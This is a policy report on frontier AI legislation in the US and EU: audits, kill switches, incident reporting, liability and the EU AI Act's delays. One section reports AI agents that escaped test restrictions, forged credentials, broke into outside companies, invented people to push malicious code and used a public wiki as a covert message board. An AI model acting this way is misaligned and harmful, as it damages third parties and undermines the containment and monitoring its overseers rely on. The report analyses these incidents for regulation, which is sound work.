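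The bill's most important addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

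The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which would displace the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its preemption is narrower than the June draft's in that it would probably leave in place a California law on publishing summaries of training data, which the June draft would have overridden. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill's summary does not mention an end date for the preemption, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

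The bill is weaker on whistleblowers, who would have no official channel for reporting a violation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also has little detail on the office that would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have to license the IVOs, set conflict-of-interest rules for them, write minimum requirements for frameworks and decide when a modified model counts as new. The main regulations would be due within 180 days. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre, but none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections covers funding or staff for the new office.

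### Who chooses the auditor

Under both bills the developer would pick and pay its IVO, so an IVO could win business by being lenient, as with the private certifiers in California's SB 813. Losing even one client could badly hurt an IVO's business, because there are only a few frontier developers. Licensing helps because an IVO that lied could lose its whole business, but only if a regulator noticed the lie. The June draft would also have protected IVOs from liability, which might attract more organisations to the work but would give them less reason to do it well.

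There is good evidence that the method of choosing an auditor matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on about 470 factories. For roughly half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely record a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

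Congress could copy this fairly easily by having the Commerce Department assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy because Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and instruments to measure them, whereas two competent, honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A second evaluation would still reveal whether the first evaluator had skipped the work. The FRONTIER Act relies on milder protections, including disclosure of who funds each IVO and an annual report to Congress on whether the IVOs are independent of the industry.

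### Powers to stop a model

In July, while testing models internally, OpenAI lost control of AI agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face. Days after OpenAI confirmed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to report incidents, preserve the records that investigators need and be able to shut down a model immediately. The Secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence could order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

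A shutdown switch works if the model runs on the developer's own computers. It would not stop copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, or copies run from stolen weights. Using it could also be very disruptive, because hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the same model as the malfunctioning agent. The bill provides for graduated responses, and slowing a system or cutting off one of its tools would often be enough.

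Congress would have to decide who is in charge before passing both Lieu and Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act, because the two conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, while Lieu and Moran's bill would divide that power among three officials. A single decision-maker is easier for a developer to deal with and to challenge in court. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, and its Secretary might hesitate to shut down a major exporter's product.

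Another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules for containing models during tests and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, ten members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, urged House leaders to move AI legislation before "warning shots" turned into catastrophes. They wrote in their letter that dozens of bipartisan bills had already cleared committees (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

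*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was meanwhile negotiating a bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws.

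This would be a much bigger change than disclosure. A regulator that can block a release has to judge a model within weeks, and each week of delay keeps the model from people it would help. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear how dangerous a model would have to be for the regulator to block it, or who would test it. The duty of care might add little for people who can already sue for negligence. But if the government could enforce it before anyone was hurt, it would matter less that a developer could not pay for a catastrophe.

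Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own six-point framework on 7 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, set safety requirements for frontier models. The government and outside organisations would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the requirements. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who suggested dividing the tests by expertise. National security agencies might check whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon, and private testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because private testers cannot easily get the classified information the weapons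 tests would require. Cantwell left penalties and other enforcement for later negotiations.

### The November proposals and the new Congress

On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. She explains the main changes in her December essay. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest developers. Those developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, if a developer failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk.

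The power to order corrections fills a large gap in the July bill, under which the Commerce Secretary could act only when a catastrophe was imminent. A regulator that found weak security around a model's weights could order the developer to fix it without arguing that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. Smaller orders would also disrupt users less, so officials would have less reason to delay them.

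Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors differ from most of the others on state law. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

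| Proposal | Outside checks | Power to restrict a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed private body, every six months | No power to block a release | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Annual audit, and continuous assessment of the very largest developers | Suspension or limits if catastrophe is imminent | Overrides state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
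| Trahan's revision, November | Evaluators working inside the largest developers | Also corrective orders and pauses for inadequate precautions | Text still to come |
| Senate talks, September | Testing, but negotiators disagreed over who would do it | Government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Outside review | Emergency power to stop a model | States may go further |

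Trahan's essay praises the three state laws and calls the attempt to ban such laws a near disaster, yet her July bill would have displaced all three. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because her bill would have replaced the state rules with something stronger, whereas the 2025 ban would have left nothing in their place. But the federal replacement would depend on the Commerce Department to write the regulations and license enough IVOs, and if it failed to do either, the states could not fill the gap.

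None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and neither appears to have approved it. Like the pending liability bills, it will expire in early January, so Trahan will probably have to introduce the revised version in the next Congress. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee once Democrats take over, and EconoTimes reports that the party plans to require independent testing of advanced models. Some Republicans support that requirement too, but preemption, which Cruz wants in any federal standard, may be harder to negotiate.

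States are acting without waiting for Congress. Trahan writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Unless Congress overrides the state laws first, developers will have to comply with New York's from 1 January 2027 and undergo audits under Illinois's a year later.

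## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests

AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, just over six months after California's duty to report critical safety incidents took effect. Within ten weeks of the break-in, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government testing body had disclosed similar incidents.

All of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Typically, the tester invents a company, hides a piece of information on its network and tells the model to find it. The tester also switches off the usual safeguards so the result reflects everything the model can do. Switching them off is safe only if the model cannot attack anyone outside the test.

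### What happened

OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but on 8 July they found a way around the restrictions. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they entered part of its systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had attacked it.

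The next day, according to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July led the company to its own agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. The agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services, according to OpenAI (2026).

That announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, first in April. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic identified the incidents by 24 July, began notifying the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had reached two of the organisations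 by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and told the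 public on 4 August. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

Also on 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, which runs such tests for several developers, found the case. Irregular had also built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents.

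Two days later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had hacked another company during testing by Irregular. The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* was an exclusive, so Meta may have confirmed the incident when it did because a reporter asked about it.

Gemini broke into three companies in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins much later, on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google's security team contacted the three companies. Gemini reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

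No law appears to have prompted any of these public statements. The companies and AISI chose to make them, or reporters got there first.

### What counts as a reportable incident

| Rule | Can an incident count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the damage is catastrophic, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
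| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU code of practice | Yes, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one from loss of control over a model and the other from tampering with or theft of its weights. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the threshold of 50 victims counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A cyberattack by an unsupervised agent can qualify as this third kind only if it passes that threshold or does more than $1 billion of damage. The break-ins of 2026 fell far short of both.

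The remaining kind does not require any harm. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such behaviour does not count if it occurred in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

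This probably excludes most of the incidents. The Anthropic, Meta and Google models went through connections that people had left open by mistake, so they did not have to deceive their developers. AISI's agents did deceive people, but those people worked on outside software projects. AISI is also not a developer, so SB 53 does not require it to report anything.

OpenAI's case is much closer. Its agents forged credentials and got past the company's network controls. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI itself, and some of the earlier evasion happened during training, not in a test. OpenAI could argue that fooling software is different from deceiving a developer. But it called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", which makes it awkward to argue that the agents revealed no increase in risk. If the definition applied, a report was due by 4 August, 15 days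 after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests. Even the versions legislators receive may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). OpenAI may also have had to mention the incident in a risk summary to the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

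New York's law will have the same gap when it takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. That provision would very likely have included OpenAI's incident and perhaps some of the others, but the March 2026 amendments removed it.

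The EU code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act, fits these incidents best. Its deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach starts when a developer learns its model was involved. Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report its first three incidents, and Google until early August. Reports go to the European Commission, not the public, so Google could have met the deadline and still told nobody else until September.

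Even under the code, a company could argue that it did not have to report a break-in that caused little damage, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI could add that it never intended to release the prototype behind most of the attack. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on sale. Meta has not signed the code, but the act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

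Ordinary data-breach laws cover smaller harms, but they generally require the company that held the data to report the breach, which it cannot do if it has not noticed the intrusion.

### Who is liable when an agent breaks in

Computer-crime laws mostly punish intentional acts. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Someone who directs an agent to break into a bank's systems clearly meets both tests. But the staff who ran these evaluations meant to attack fictional companies, and a court cannot convict an agent. The American statute also lets victims sue for damages, but they must prove the same intent.

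A company that repeats a test after seeing its agents escape is in a worse legal position, although knowing about a risk is still closer to recklessness than to intent. OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, and they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. They made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

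That history would matter a great deal in a negligence case, because negligence does not require intent. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have prevented its incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran. A court applying Judge Hand's test would consider the burden of these precautions, and neither looks expensive compared with training a frontier model.

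The victims would have more trouble with damages. Ramakrishnan's hypothetical agent that keeps entering another firm's database is now quite close to reality. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and hire forensic specialists, but courts often refuse to compensate such purely financial losses in negligence. An older claim, for interfering with someone's property, has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected such a claim over unwanted emails because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. A company whose records Claude deleted in one of the Anthropic incidents might have a better case.

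Contract law could fill part of the gap where the victim had an agreement with the tester. OpenAI, for example, was already a Hugging Face customer. GitHub, which hosts the software project AISI's agent targeted, confirmed that the agents' behaviour broke its terms. Most American states recognise contracts that software makes on someone's behalf even if no human reviewed them, so a tester might be bound even if its agent opened the account. But a company that an agent finds by chance would usually have no contract with anyone involved.

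Irregular and the developers might also blame each other. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that they had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Their contracts may settle who ultimately pays, but a victim could bring a negligence claim against both.

As of early December 2026, no victim appears to have sued over the break-ins, and no authority seems to have charged or fined anyone for them. The complaints that eight states filed against OpenAI in October mention computer crimes by AI agents, but they would not get Hugging Face any compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to models for defending its systems. Some victims may have settled privately.

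### Did voluntary disclosure work?

In some respects, voluntary disclosure worked better than the statutes would have. OpenAI identified itself within a day of making the connection. Its announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and as a result at least two organisations learned of intrusions they had missed. Both developers published far more than the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires.

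Anthropic also publicly revised its explanation of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude had acted recklessly and explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and employees. SB 53 allows but doesn't require developers to amend an incident report when they learn more.

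However, companies could disclose only the incidents they had looked for and found. Anthropic discovered its January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, and later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Hugging Face had already published its account when OpenAI came forward, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the victim hadn't noticed. Because so many of the known cases involve Irregular, they are good evidence of one company's mistakes but very weak evidence about developers that have never searched their records.

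Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The American government then set up a confidential system for pilots and others to report near misses. NASA, which cannot punish anyone, receives the reports and removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the violator reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

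Airlines must also immediately report certain dangerous events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely. SB 53 has no real equivalent. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network without hurting anyone would usually fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

Aviation's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy. A report about one flight among millions is easy to anonymise, but there are so few AI developers that readers could often guess which one a report described. Protecting companies from fines would encourage them to look for problems, though victims should probably keep their right to sue, as they do in aviation. Requiring testing companies to report incidents would also help. Irregular knew about incidents at several developers by late July, but SB 53 allowed but did not require it to report them.

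Reporting near misses would delay useful AI much less than restricting the tests or the models. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a more isolated test might miss a real danger. Safeguards on models can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead.

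Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would require reports of near misses, but Congress would still have to define them. Aviation's list of dangerous events suggests a workable rule requiring developers to report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage.

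## The EU AI Act

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law, and planned to apply it in stages over three years. The plan depended on regulators in 27 countries, a new office in Brussels able to examine frontier models, and technical standards that nobody had yet written. The standards and many of the regulators were late, so the EU postponed the rules that relied on them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

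### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act regulates most AI systems by how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring borrowers and guiding surgical robots, but regulates them more strictly than most other uses. It places few or no requirements on most other systems.

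Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The high-risk rules would require it to assess and reduce the software's risks, check the training data, keep records, let a human oversee the software, and make the software appropriately accurate and secure. The company would then carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets these requirements. It could do this itself, but some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. A national authority could inspect the software later and fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

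The Act does not specify how accurate an AI system must be. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The company can choose another method, but it must then persuade regulators that the method is adequate.

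The Dutch company would probably build its software on another developer's general-purpose model, and the Act has separate rules for those models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

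The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can add smaller models to this category, and a developer can argue that its model should not be included. Wang and colleagues cite the Act as a law that explicitly separates general-purpose models from single-task systems, which many American state proposals fail to do.

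### The code of practice

The Commission had 13 independent experts draw up a code of practice for model developers, so developers did not have to wait for harmonised standards. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It appeared in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties began.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation. No Chinese developer is on the list.

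Signing the code of practice does not guarantee that a developer complies with the Act. But companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission says that other companies must demonstrate compliance by other means. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That seems exaggerated, since Meta declined and still sells its products in Europe, but companies do have an incentive to sign.

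The experts finished the code in less than a year, while the high-risk standards have taken more than three. The standards are harder to write because a committee has to get companies and national bodies from across Europe to agree, and has to turn a right such as non-discrimination into something an engineer can measure. Under the code, a few wealthy developers mostly describe and follow a process for managing risk, and several of them already had one.

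### Late standards and missing regulators

In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing their national authorities. This left companies without an official to ask about the rules and delayed the approval of outside assessors, whom a national authority must designate.

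*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to these delays and concludes that keeping to the original date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, also reports that businesses were worried about August 2026 because they lacked standards and guidance.

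Companies had already been lobbying for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. EU leaders were also calling for simpler rules across the economy, and the AI changes were part of a series of ten packages covering areas from farming to chemicals. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the AI package through the European Parliament, argued that it would keep technology companies building in Europe, according to ComplexDiscovery.

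The missing standards would probably have forced some delay even without industry pressure and worries about competitiveness. But they don't explain why the EU also permanently relaxed several duties, so these other factors must have mattered too.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, with a latest possible start date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states turned those latest dates into fixed start dates.

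| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
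| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No such ban | December 2026 |

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either postpone the rules a second time or enforce them without standards.

The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into machinery law. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only makes a machine more convenient does not count. Since February 2025 companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's guide, is therefore not quite right to say that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

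The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for high-risk systems that are already on the market. If the Dutch company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The company therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the software fairer. The exemption will matter less for companies that have to redesign their products often to stay competitive.

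Job applicants will wait an extra 16 months for these protections, although equality and data-protection law still apply. The delay also slightly weakens the new Product Liability Directive. Until the high-risk rules apply, an injured person cannot get a court to presume that a product is defective by showing that it breaches them.

### Powers over model developers

The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the office can demand documents, test a model or have somebody else test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or make the developer withdraw it. Before giving an order, the Commission usually talks to the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then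 makes binding.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion of annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The maximum under the American state laws is $3 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so a developer that withholds evidence still risks a fine.

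Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that most went to companies that had not been talking to the office informally, which suggests that the office was partly trying to find out whom it was regulating.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the activity for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, but the Commission would not say when it had received the report. As in California, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

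On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely. It would hurt the European businesses that rely on the model, and it would not directly stop the developer from running dangerous tests in California. But the threat of losing European customers could persuade a developer to test more carefully.

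In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

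The investigation may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model's release. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the tests. Their argument is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents were on the real internet. But legislators had planned trials in mind, and a court might not extend the phrase to an accidental escape. If the lawyers are right, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model and have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

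As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer or restricted any model under the Act. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, so this is not yet evidence of weakness.

### The AI Office's staff

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 working on AI safety, most in technical roles (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Many of the others promote AI research and adoption in Europe. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that handle compliance and safety. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who fought for the AI Liability Directive, argued in 2024 that those units needed at least 200.

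The Omnibus extended the office's supervision to AI products built on a model from the same company, such as ChatGPT, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the office to act against one of these products, it must agree or explain its refusal within four months.

The Omnibus also calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" at the office, but that same month the Commission advertised about 40 enforcement jobs for 2027 on one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years. According to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the jobs are for people who can test models, secure their weights and investigate loss of control, and they depend on next year's budget. Only EU citizens can apply, which rules out most people who have done this work at American and British laboratories.

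Pay is another obstacle. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The office's budget was €46.5 million, less than half what Britain's testing institute had started with. At least two of the office's staff had moved to that institute. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, filling at least one important vacancy.

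Outside experts can make up for some of this. Rules that took effect on 10 August let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and specify how the developer must give them access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A panel of 60 scientists also advises the AI Office and held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

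These experts cannot replace permanent staff, who still have to decide what to test, recognise a poor evaluation and defend the result against a developer's lawyers. Many other governments have the same weakness. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) surveyed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in learning to evaluate models or verify what companies tell them.

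### Products that reached Europe late

Some AI products have reached Europeans months after they reached Americans. These delays are well documented, and most of the best-known ones are due to laws other than the AI Act, though the Act's critics often cite them.

| Product | First release | EU release | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
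| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | A privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |

All four products arrived before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, though the companies could have been preparing for those duties. Privacy law is a more plausible explanation than the AI Act for delays that affected both the EU and Britain, because Britain kept most of the EU's privacy law when it left but has no equivalent of the Act. OpenAI held Sora back from both, and it left both out again when it launched ChatGPT's health version in January 2026.

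Meta has also withheld some models from the EU altogether. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming image-understanding models there because European regulation was too unpredictable. This supports the view that uncertainty does more damage than the duties themselves, because companies can budget for a known test more easily than for one that has not been written.

The Commission's estimates suggest that an established company could afford the high-risk duties. In 2021 it put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's price. But a study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a start-up with a single product, that expense could be an obstacle even if a standard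 explained the duty clearly. The Omnibus partly addresses this problem by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality-management system, which previously only the very smallest could do.

There is little sign that the Act's duties alone keep frontier models out of Europe. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America at the same time in August 2025, five days after the duties began and with a code of practice available. But large developers can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so the release is weak evidence about smaller developers. American policy can also interrupt Europe's access. Cornelißen notes that US restrictions affected Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

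The high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone, so nobody can measure how much they delay deployment. If the standards are ready well before December 2027 and companies still withhold hiring or lending tools from Europe, uncertainty about the requirements will be a much less convincing explanation for their absence.

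## The US government's AI testing centre

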